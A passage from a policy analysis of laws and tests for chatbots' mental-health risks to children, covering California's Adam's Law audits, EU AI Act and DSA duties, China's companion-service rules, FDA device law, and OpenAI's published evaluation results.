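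The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do with financial audits. Under AB 1405, reasonable payment is not in itself a conflict of interest. Accountants in good standing can follow their profession's existing standards instead of most of the new rules, which largely meets a request the California Society of Certified Public Accountants made while Adam's Law was before the legislature.

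The most valuable rule in AB 1405 may be that auditors must report the limits of their work, including what they did not assess and what evidence or access they lacked. If an operator withheld its test transcripts, the auditor should therefore report that.

First audits under Adam's Law are due by January 1, 2029. The state must open AB 1405's auditor registry by the same date, when registration also becomes compulsory. AB 1405's independence rules apply to registered auditors, so unless the registry opens early, an operator could complete its first audit in 2028 with an auditor those rules don't bind. Adam's Law would still require an independent third party, but the version of the audit section that should apply does not define independence.

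That version also does not require the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The official summary of Adam's Law still mentions this requirement, but it appears only in the version written in case AB 1405 failed. Under AB 1405, the auditor signs a statement that the audit followed that law's rules.

#### Who sees the results

The full report goes to the operator. Within 30 business days, the operator must send the Attorney General a summary, and a company officer must attest that it is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days of receiving the report, the operator must post a "high-level summary" on its website.

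The Attorney General can obtain the full report "for cause" and use it for enforcement, but must otherwise keep it confidential. The operator may first redact trade secrets and private information if it explains what it withheld. The act doesn't define "cause." If an operator's summary left out a serious problem, the Attorney General might need a complaint or a news story to learn that there was reason to request the full report.

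### Penalties and lawsuits

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. It's unclear which children would count as affected by a missing assessment. If 100,000 children used a chatbot that its operator had negligently failed to assess, and a court counted all of them, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. If the court counted only children whom an assessment would have protected, a prosecutor might struggle to identify any.

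Families can sue only when an operator actually harms a child by violating the rules on crisis protocols, safeguards, default settings, notices or prohibited behavior. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Lena's mother could sue over the chatbot telling Lena that she needn't worry her mother, if the remark caused such distress. She couldn't sue the operator for failing to do an assessment or an audit, but the lack of testing might help her argue that the operator's precautions were unreasonable.

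### One operator, two updates

Suppose that Lena's chatbot is open to teenagers, belongs to a company with $2 billion in revenue, and was on the market before the act applied. In September 2027, the company adds memory and a warmer tone. Adding memory makes the update a substantial modification, so the company must complete an assessment before releasing it.

The company runs 1,000 conversations between simulated lonely teenagers and each version (all figures are invented). The old version discourages the teenager from confiding in an adult in 10 conversations, and the new version does so in 30. The company adds a filter, the number falls to 12, and it releases the update after documenting the tests and the filter. Memory must be off by default for younger children, but the company may turn it on for Lena, who is 16, if it has effective guardrails.

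No auditor reviews any of this before release. The rule about auditing riskier modifications applies only after an operator's first audit, which this company completes in December 2028. By then, the 2027 version may no longer be available, in which case the auditor can only read documents about it.

In March 2030, the company again extends the memory and makes the tone warmer. This time, if the assessment shows an increased risk to children, the company must have an audit before release. Otherwise, it can release the update immediately, and its next regular audit is due in December.

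In this round, the number of bad conversations per 1,000 rises from 12 to 20. That difference could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 conversations for each version, a rise from 120 to 200 would be very hard to attribute to chance. The act sets no minimum number of tests, so a company that tests less is less likely to find an increase and face a delay. It also doesn't specify whether to compare versions before or after the company adds new safeguards. The auditor could criticize the company's judgment in December, but by then children would have been using the new version for nine months.

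Requiring an audit before every major release, whatever the assessment found, would remove this incentive. But it would be expensive for companies that update their products every few months, and it could delay safety improvements.

### What changed during the negotiations

The bill that lawmakers debated in the spring would have given the state much more information. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, describes many of the provisions that lawmakers later removed. Most of them were still in the draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered on July 1.

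| Subject | Drafts of April to July 2026 | Final act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Evidence to consider | Likelihood of harm, differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities, data from actual use, research | Results for each harm, methods, benchmarks and research, experts consulted |
| Audits | Every year, under rules from the Attorney General | Every two years from 2029, and before some riskier updates |
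| Audit reports | Full report to the Attorney General | Summary; full report only for cause |
| Information for the public | Yearly report by the Attorney General | Summary by each operator |
| Outside researchers | Access to anonymized, aggregated audit data | No access |
| Punitive damages | Available | Not listed |

The change in timing has drawbacks, but it means a company must examine its product before release, when it can still change the product cheaply. With a yearly assessment, which the final act replaced, a company could have released a risky version in February and not examined it until December.

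Earlier drafts required companies to consider data from actual use, but the final act does not. If an operator learned from its logs that its heaviest teenage users were chatting longer every month, it would not have to assess this unless it also changed the chatbot. CalChamber correctly pointed out that nobody has usage data on a chatbot that is not yet public. Lawmakers could have solved that problem by requiring a second assessment six months after release.

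The yearly public report would have contained a summary of each audit, rates of compliance and common deficiencies. Under the final act, each operator writes its own public summary, and operators don't have to use the same categories or measures. Researchers who want to compare companies will have to rely on what each company chooses to include.

#### The arguments of industry

CalChamber's main objection to audits was that auditors need clear standards to check against, and none exist for a product's effects on minors. The coalition wrote that even career researchers have not reached clear conclusions about technology's effects, so an auditing firm could hardly do better. This would be a strong argument against asking auditors to judge whether a chatbot harms children. Under the final act, though, auditors mostly check whether a company has the required controls. They are able to check this,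 but the results provide less information about the effects on children.

The coalition also complained about cost. It wrote that companies under the EU's Digital Services Act had spent millions of dollars on a small pool of qualified auditors and had to start a new audit as soon as they finished the last one. Some of the bill's supporters shared part of this concern, including Oakland Privacy, which wanted the bill to protect adults too and recommended audits every two years instead of every year. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said that audits and yearly assessments would burden small firms disproportionately. The $500 million threshold addresses much of that complaint.

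Its argument that mandatory publication could make risk analyses less candid deserves more attention. Companies normally keep these analyses confidential, and staff might fear that publishing them would lead to lawsuits. The final act reduces this danger by keeping assessments unpublished, though plaintiffs may still obtain them in court. Keeping them unpublished also prevents the public from seeing the test results.

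TechNet, another trade group, pointed out that the bill fixed many safeguards in advance, including the two-hour daily limit, even though a risk assessment is supposed to help a company fit its safeguards to its own product. A 17-year-old who uses a general assistant for schoolwork faces different risks from one who talks to a simulated boyfriend. The final act keeps the daily limit for both unless a parent changes it.

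#### OpenAI and the child advocates

Adam's Law builds on the framework of an earlier proposal that OpenAI helped to write. At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, introduced a ballot measure that included risk assessments and audits. Other child safety groups criticized it, and Children Now said it had "numerous loopholes". The two sponsors put the measure on hold.

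OpenAI then took part in the negotiations over Adam's Law, which sources told Forlini were intense at times. The company said its role was to explain how the latest models work and how they differ from social media. It also said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved. After the bill passed, Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, wrote that it would "set the standard for AI youth safety". Nobody has published an account of who asked for what, so it isn't possible to tell which of the lost provisions OpenAI opposed, if any.

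The advocacy groups Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective instead asked for language from a New York bill that built on AB 1064, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025. AB 1064 would in effect have set a pass-or-fail test, letting operators offer children a chatbot only if it was not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, sexual exchanges and certain other behavior. Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. His concern was reasonable, since no developer can show that a language model is incapable of producing a particular kind of reply.

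Adam's Law lists behaviors that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. Adam Raine's parents called the law "a serious and much needed step forward".

### The compelled-speech objection

A court could strike down the risk assessment requirement before it produces much evidence, because California has already lost a similar case. Its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 required online businesses to write a data protection impact assessment for services that children were likely to use. Businesses had to consider whether a service could expose children to harmful content or contact, and make a plan to reduce the risk. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, sued.

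In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, kept this requirement blocked. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. The court found that the requirement "clearly compels speech" because businesses had to give an opinion on how their services might harm children (quoted in Byte Back, 2024). California argued that the law was about how companies handled data, but the judges disagreed because the required reports also covered harmful content.

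The duty to reduce risks further weakened the state's case. It required companies to identify and limit harmful content, which the government could not do directly without censoring speech. According to AEI, the court described this as an attempt to "indirectly censor" what children see online. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which a law survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

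NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to block a provision entirely, not just for one company. Such challenges are difficult to win because a law may be valid in many situations. Here the court reasoned that the same objection applied in every case, because every business writing such a report had to ask whether children might see harmful material (Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*).

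#### How far the ruling reaches

Adam's Law has the same basic structure. In every assessment, an operator must address psychological harm to children, much of which would come from words, and then act on the risks it identifies. NetChoice or a chatbot company could challenge the law using almost the same reasoning as the 2024 opinion.

California could reply that the design code concerned material children might encounter across the internet, including other people's posts, while Adam's Law concerns the output of the operator's own product. It could add that operators must summarize test results and methods, which are closer to facts than to opinions about what is harmful. Courts are more lenient when a state makes businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" to prevent consumer deception. But a company might reasonably answer that what counts as severe emotional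 harm to a child is controversial.

The state could also argue that a chatbot's replies are not protected speech because no person chose the words. In the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer III's death, a federal judge in Florida refused to accept Character.AI's First Amendment defense at an early stage, but the case later settled, so there is no authoritative ruling on the question. Even if the state clearly won this argument, a court might still strike down the assessment requirement, because the operator has to write the assessment itself, and the First Amendment protects a company's own statements whether or not it protects its chatbot's replies.

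Lawmakers do not seem to have examined this problem closely. The Senate Judiciary Committee's constitutional analysis covers advertising and notices to children, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection focused on whether chatbot output is speech. Neither discussion addresses whether the state can compel an operator to write a risk assessment.

#### Later rulings

The Ninth Circuit has since ruled more favorably on California's other rules for children online. In September 2025, it largely upheld a state law on addictive social media, according to *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting the state in the design code case.

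On March 12, 2026, the court ruled on the design code again. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains that NetChoice had not met the demanding standard for blocking the code's age-estimation rule or its definition of covered businesses. The age-estimation ruling helps Adam's Law, which also depends on estimating users' ages. But the code's impact assessment requirement remained blocked, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective*.

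The court also continued to block the design code's limits on data use and its ban on manipulative design because they were probably too vague. A law is unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it forbids. Adam's Law may be challenged for the same reason where it refers to "severe" harm to a "reasonable child", but its ban on simulating romantic interest in a child is much clearer.

The assessment is therefore probably among the more vulnerable parts of Adam's Law. The assessment's sections on privacy and discrimination are safer than its section on psychological harm because they refer to existing legal standards. If a court struck down the assessment, the rest of the act could survive, since its provisions are severable. The regular audits would continue, but nothing would trigger the audit before a riskier update, which depends on an assessment.

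The same objection could affect other laws. The National Law Review counted 18 state privacy laws that require assessments of some high-risk uses of data. Those that require a company to assess only how it handles personal information are easier to defend than a law that requires it to assess the effects of words.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

Congress could make the constitutional question irrelevant by passing a law that overrides state rules on AI. In 2025, some Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration pushed for a moratorium on such rules. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said he supported the goal of a national approach, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave tens of millions of dollars to a political group that opposed state AI laws, according to Forlini. In July of that year, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium from a budget bill.

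In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The order also called for a proposed federal statute that would override state AI laws, with an exception for state child safety protections. Adam's Law would probably qualify for that exception, but Congress would not have to include it.

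Newsom called for national AI rules when he signed AB 1405 in September 2026. States were still regulating AI largely on their own at the time, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI said it would prefer that the federal government require independent technical assessments, but it called California's laws a step in the right direction.

California's assessments could continue under a federal law that set a minimum standard and let states go further. Companies could probably use one document for both, because Adam's Law accepts an assessment written for another law if its scope and effect are substantially similar. If a federal law instead replaced state rules without requiring its own assessments, regulators would again have to rely on ordering companies to hand over whatever records they had chosen to keep.

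## Evidence that public authorities review: the EU, China and medical-device law

Under Adam's Law, a risk assessment stays in the operator's files until an auditor or a prosecutor asks for it. The EU and China make some companies send their assessments to a public body. US medical-device law is stricter, because a company can't sell a new kind of treatment until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the evidence for it. But each regime covers only some chatbots, and the general assistants that most people turn to for emotional support often aren't fully covered, or aren't covered at all.

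### The EU AI Act's duties for the most advanced models

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and for the products that use them. Among models, those with "systemic risk" face the heaviest duties. The Act defines this as a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale through the products that use it. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model's capabilities are advanced enough to qualify if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

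Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The Act says little about how to do the assessment. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) supply the method in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, the Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting, and the code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Most of the relevant developers have signed.

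CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describe the main steps:

1. The developer lists the systemic risks its model might pose. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, including risks to public health.
2. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about in practice.
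3. It analyzes how likely and how severe the harm would be, partly by testing the model.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and goes through the process again.

According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the developer must then send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, before placing the model on the market. The report covers the risks, the analysis and the safeguards.

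#### Whether mental health counts as a systemic risk

Under harmful manipulation, the code mainly covers strategic attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers, for example through personalized persuasion. A chatbot that tells Lena it would miss her may not fit that description. Nobody planned to manipulate her, and the chatbot may just have learned that affectionate replies please people.

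Public health is a better fit. Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, argues that developers of chatbots like ChatGPT must assess and reduce risks to public mental health. *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* (Besliu, 2025) quotes him and a Dutch MEP, Kim van Sparrentak, who doubts that the testing requirements go far enough.

Benifei's reading is plausible, but it leaves developers a lot of discretion. They must assess the four listed risks, but they have to assess mental health only if they conclude that their model poses a systemic risk to it, and they could cite the lack of population-level proof to argue that it doesn't. A developer that includes the risk still chooses the scenarios and decides how much risk to accept. Two careful companies could therefore send the AI Office reports on emotional reliance that can't be compared.

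The code also calls for developers to use outside evaluators as well as their own testers. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception could matter for user harm because few evaluators have experience with conversations that last for weeks.

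After release, developers must keep monitoring their models and report serious incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the code specifies how to analyze the monitoring data. One developer could count complaints while another surveys users, and both might comply.

### What the AI Office can demand or test itself

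Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents and information, evaluate models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. A report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), traces these powers to Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The office can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

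The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it tests a model, according to *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. It also needs one of two grounds. Either the information it requested was insufficient to judge whether the developer complies, or it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

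The office may hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal testing and safeguards before requesting access, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. If it then requests access, its decision must name the technical means, the conditions and a time limit. Under the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the decision may also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

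Speed and capacity matter more for user harm than for many other risks. To find out what a model does after a month of nightly conversations, an evaluator might send it 2,000 messages as a simulated teenager and repeat the month a few hundred times. A slow connection or a low message limit could make that impossible.

A harder problem is that Article 92 gives access to the model but not to the finished product Lena uses. According to the law firm CMS, the draft implementing regulation allowed the Commission to demand source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and access to hosting infrastructure. Even with all of these, the Commission couldn't reproduce an app that another company had built on the model.

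#### Enforcement so far

The AI Office says it will try "technical compliance dialogues" first and use its formal powers where these talks aren't enough. On August 24, three weeks after gaining those powers, it sent its first formal information requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

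In November, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. These were mainly security incidents. Chatbots' effects on users have had less attention, though members of a Commission advisory forum discussed AI companions on November 16 as a possible topic for future work.

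Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to become able to check claims about test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. Their concern is reasonable, because the AI Office will receive far more information than California but still depends on the company's account unless it runs a test.

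The EU AI Office may not have enough staff to run many evaluations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. The change that drew the most attention postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Most chatbots aren't in that category, and the delay left the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models intact. The Omnibus also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images, effective December 2, 2026.

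#### Rules for the finished product

Products face lighter rules. A chatbot must tell users they are dealing with AI, and the Act prohibits systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. The AI Office enforces these rules when one company provides both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or when the product is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities enforce them in all other cases, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

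A national authority would therefore usually oversee a small companion app that runs on someone else's model. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact.

The ban on manipulation could in principle cover emotional reliance, but Besliu notes that it refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. Proving purpose requires internal messages and design documents, which companies rarely volunteer. Employees could supply this evidence through the confidential whistleblower channel that the AI Office has opened, for example if they had seen their company keep guilt-tripping messages because they held teenagers' attention.

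### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, addresses mental health more directly. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must start complying with the category's extra duties by January 2027. These include assessing and reducing negative effects on minors and on users' "physical and mental well-being", according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

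ChatGPT qualified through its web search, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. It isn't clear how far the duties extend to ordinary conversation. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) compares ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. Lena's chemistry questions might trigger a web search, but the late-night conversations that matter here probably wouldn't.

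Article 34 of the DSA could still cover them. It requires a company to assess the design of its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system. The chat and search functions share an interface, and a user can move between them within a conversation, so it would be artificial to assess a reply about self-harm only when the chatbot had looked something up. But the Commission's designation decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and OpenAI could contest the broader reading.

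If the Commission adopts that reading, the DSA would produce several kinds of evidence:

- **Risk assessments.** OpenAI would have to assess its service every year, and also before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on the listed risks. A new kind of memory might qualify.
- **Independent audits.** An outside auditor would check every year whether OpenAI had met its duties, at OpenAI's expense.
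- **Published reports.** Within three months of receiving each audit report, OpenAI would have to publish it along with the risk assessment, although it could remove confidential information.
- **Researcher access.** Vetted researchers could request data that OpenAI doesn't publish, to study systemic risks and whether its safeguards work.

The publication rule improves on Adam's Law, which requires only a high-level summary of the audit, but it will take a while to have any effect. The first platforms under the DSA began complying in August 2023 and published their reports in November 2024. At that pace, OpenAI's report would appear around April 2028.

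Researcher access may be even more valuable. A team could compare how much time the heaviest teenage users spend on ChatGPT before and after an update, which no outsider can now measure. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using the same right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Unvetted researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which won't help much in studying private conversations. Requests for chat data also raise serious privacy problems, and OpenAI could refuse some of these requests if the Commission decides that the designation doesn't cover chat.

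The DSA can also apply to chatbots through the platforms that host them. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexual images made with its chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security. A companion app that has a few million European users and is not hosted on such a platform escapes the DSA's strictest duties, even if its users are intensely attached to it. The threshold for those duties is based on the number of users, so it measures how widely a harm might spread but not how badly it affects each person.

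### China's assessment of human-like services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Five government agencies published the measures on April 10, 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research unless these involve such interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

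Under that last condition, the measures could cover some general assistants. An assistant that answers homework questions is exempt, but it might be covered if it remembered Lena's troubles and comforted her every night. The measures don't specify how much emotional interaction is needed for an assistant to be covered, or whether the provider's design matters more than how people use the assistant.

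City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, lists when a provider must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the cyberspace office of its province:

- when it launches a human-like service or adds such features to an existing one
- when new technology causes a major change in the service
- when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
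- when there is a security risk that could affect national security or the public interest
- in other cases that the authorities specify.

Even an app with 500 users needs an assessment when it launches. It needs another when it grows past a user threshold, which makes sense because the operator knows much more about its users by then. Provincial and national offices can also order an assessment at any time.

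#### What the assessment covers

The provider must report how it recognizes users in an extreme state, responds to them and intervenes. It must also report how many users it has, how long they use the service and how old they are. The report must also cover how the provider protects children and older people, how it handles complaints and training data, and what it has done about serious risks that it or the authorities found.

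So the provincial office routinely receives some exposure data, including information on usage time that the FTC had to demand by special order. Unlike the FTC's order, the measures don't require percentiles.

The list doesn't name emotional dependence, although other articles mention it repeatedly. Providers must not flatter users to the point of causing dependence and damaging their relationships, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service. They must be able to warn about excessive dependence, and must remind people of the time after every two hours of continuous use. A provider could describe these precautions under the heading of safety measures, but nothing clearly requires it to report how many users have become dependent. Usage time is a poor measure of dependence, because a person who spends three hours a day writing a fantasy story with a chatbot may be perfectly well,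 while another may be in trouble after 40 minutes.

The measures are clearer about acute distress. If a user clearly shows an intention to attempt suicide, the provider must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Lena wrote that everyone would be better off without her, and a provider in China would have to decide whether that was clear enough to require contacting her mother. The assessment must cover how the provider makes such decisions, but the measures set no limit on missed cases or false alarms.

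#### Review and penalties

Provincial offices must review the reports on paper every year and check the facts. If a provider hasn't done an assessment as the measures require, the office must order it to do another by a deadline and can inspect the premises if necessary. The measures don't require anyone to publish the reports, and the office shares them only with other government departments.

Providers do not need formal approval before launch. The measures tie the first assessment to the launch, which Latham & Watkins interpret as requiring the assessment beforehand. App stores do much to make up for the lack of formal approval, because they must check whether an app has done its assessment and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Removal from the stores would probably hurt a companion app much more than a fine. Fines under the measures themselves are capped at 200,000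 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has endangered someone's life or health and caused actual harm. Authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

The quality of the assessments will depend on standards that don't exist yet. When the measures took effect, Fan Kefeng, deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, called for work on supporting standards, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Until officials agree on how to test whether a chatbot detects suicidal intent, for example, each provider can choose its own test cases.

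Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also criticize the measures for unclear definitions and for identifying vulnerable people by a single criterion. They propose considering users' mental condition and adding a risk test in advance. The first proposal addresses a real weakness, since the measures give special protection to children and older people but not to a 30-year-old with a history of psychosis. But it would require companies to find out who has such a history, which many users would reasonably refuse to tell them.

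### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

Van Sparrentak complained to Besliu that Europe has "strict rules for medical devices or even toys" but lets companies release chatbots that give psychological advice. The United States has a similar gap because of how its law defines a device.

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product, including software, can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The FDA infers this intention largely from the company's advertising, labels and other statements. A chatbot is therefore a device if its company says it treats depression, while an identical chatbot marketed as a friend who always has time to listen probably isn't. The law also excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

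General assistants benefit most from this exemption because their makers present them as tools for finding information, writing and coding. Many people discuss depression with them, but that alone doesn't show that the makers intended them to treat it. A disclaimer wouldn't protect a company that also advertised its assistant as a replacement for therapy, so the exemption depends on what the company claims, however risky the conversations are.

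#### The evidence an applicant would need

The maker of a chatbot that treats depression would have to give the FDA evidence that the chatbot is safe and effective. This would probably mean a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the chatbot and who gets something else, such as an app with general information about depression. If the chatbot group improved more, the chatbot would be the likely reason. The trial could also record whether more people in that group developed suicidal thoughts. Neither the EU nor China requires evidence of this kind about what happens to users.

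On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed devices that use generative AI to treat mental illness. The FDA asked it to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression, and then variations such as a nonprescription version and a version for children. The committee discussed how to design clinical trials before marketing, including what to compare a chatbot with and which benefits and harms to measure. It also discussed continued monitoring after marketing, because a chatbot may behave differently after an update or with patients unlike those in the trial. The committee only advises, so its discussion created no new duties.

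In January 2026, the FDA reissued its guidance on general wellness products, which keeps low-risk products without medical claims largely free of device rules. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental disorder as of May 2026.

The strictest of the three regimes has thus produced almost no evidence about the chatbots people use. It also gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims. A company that wants to say its chatbot relieves depression must pay for a trial and wait for a decision, while a competitor can release a similar product without doing either if it avoids such claims. Mengesha and colleagues note that healthcare organizations have been relatively cautious about adopting AI, and that consumers have turned to general-purpose systems as health tools by default.

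### Who sets the test and who can stop a release

| Regime | Who designs the test | Who sees the result | Power over release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | The developer; the AI Office can run its own | The AI Office | No approval needed; the office can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Digital Services Act | The company, with a yearly audit | The Commission and auditors, then the public in edited form | No approval needed; the Commission can order changes and impose fines |
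| China's measures | The provider, on topics the government lists | The provincial cyberspace office and other departments | App stores must turn away apps that break the rules; authorities can stop a service |
| US device law | The company, subject to the FDA's judgment | The FDA, with a public summary if it authorizes the device | The FDA can refuse |

The FDA can judge whether to refuse a product partly because the applicant has promised a specific benefit. For example, it can weigh relief from depression against the risk of suicidal thoughts in the same patients. A general-purpose AI assistant helps one person with a tax form and another with a breakup, so no single trial could show whether its benefits outweigh its harms. Requiring FDA-style approval for every assistant would force the agency to make that judgment anyway, with much weaker evidence.

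For general assistants, the AI Office's power to run its own tests on models is probably the more promising tool. The Office could test every major model on the same month of conversations with a distressed teenager and compare the results, which companies' own reports don't allow. It doesn't have to prove a violation first, but if it justifies the tests as an investigation of systemic risk, it would have to treat damage to users' mental health as a systemic risk.

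## Tests with scripted prompts and simulated users

For the AI Office to test every major model on the same month of conversations, someone would have to write the conversations, define a bad reply and count the bad replies. Developers and academics already do this on a smaller scale.

### How to build a test

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot encourages emotional reliance in teenagers. It would normally go through six steps:

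1. It defines the harm in a taxonomy, a guide that separates worrying conversations from ordinary ones. Telling a chatbot about a bad day is ordinary. Skipping a friend's birthday to stay home with the chatbot is worrying.
2. It writes conversations that fit the guide, or collects them from real users.
3. It specifies good and bad replies. If a girl writes that the chatbot understands her better than her friends do, a good reply might be kind and ask about the friends. A bad one would agree with her.
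4. It sends the conversations to the model and saves the replies.
5. Clinicians or another language model grade the replies.
6. It reports a rate, such as the share of replies that were acceptable.

The first step can determine the result. For example, if the guide counts only declarations of love as encouraging reliance, a chatbot that tells Lena it would miss her still gets full marks.

### OpenAI's tests of October 2025

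On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress. It published test results later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company had written taxonomies for three areas, and more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating different models' replies.

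For each area, OpenAI ran an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations and reported the share of replies that complied with its taxonomy. Clinicians separately compared the new model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o.

| Area | Automated score, GPT-5 of August | Automated score, GPT-5 of October | Clinicians' finding: reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
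| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% (677 replies) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% (630 replies) |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% (507 replies) |

The automated scores suggest a much larger improvement than the clinicians found. On psychosis and mania, the share of failing replies fell from 73% to 8% in the automated tests, a cut of about 89%, while the clinicians found a cut of 39%. The two comparisons start from different older models, so their results needn't match. But they also rank the areas differently, with suicide showing the smallest improvement in the automated scores and the largest in the clinicians' ratings.

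The clinicians' results are also hard to interpret because OpenAI gives only the percentage reductions. A 39% reduction could be a fall from 50 bad replies in 100 to about 30, or from 5 to about 3.

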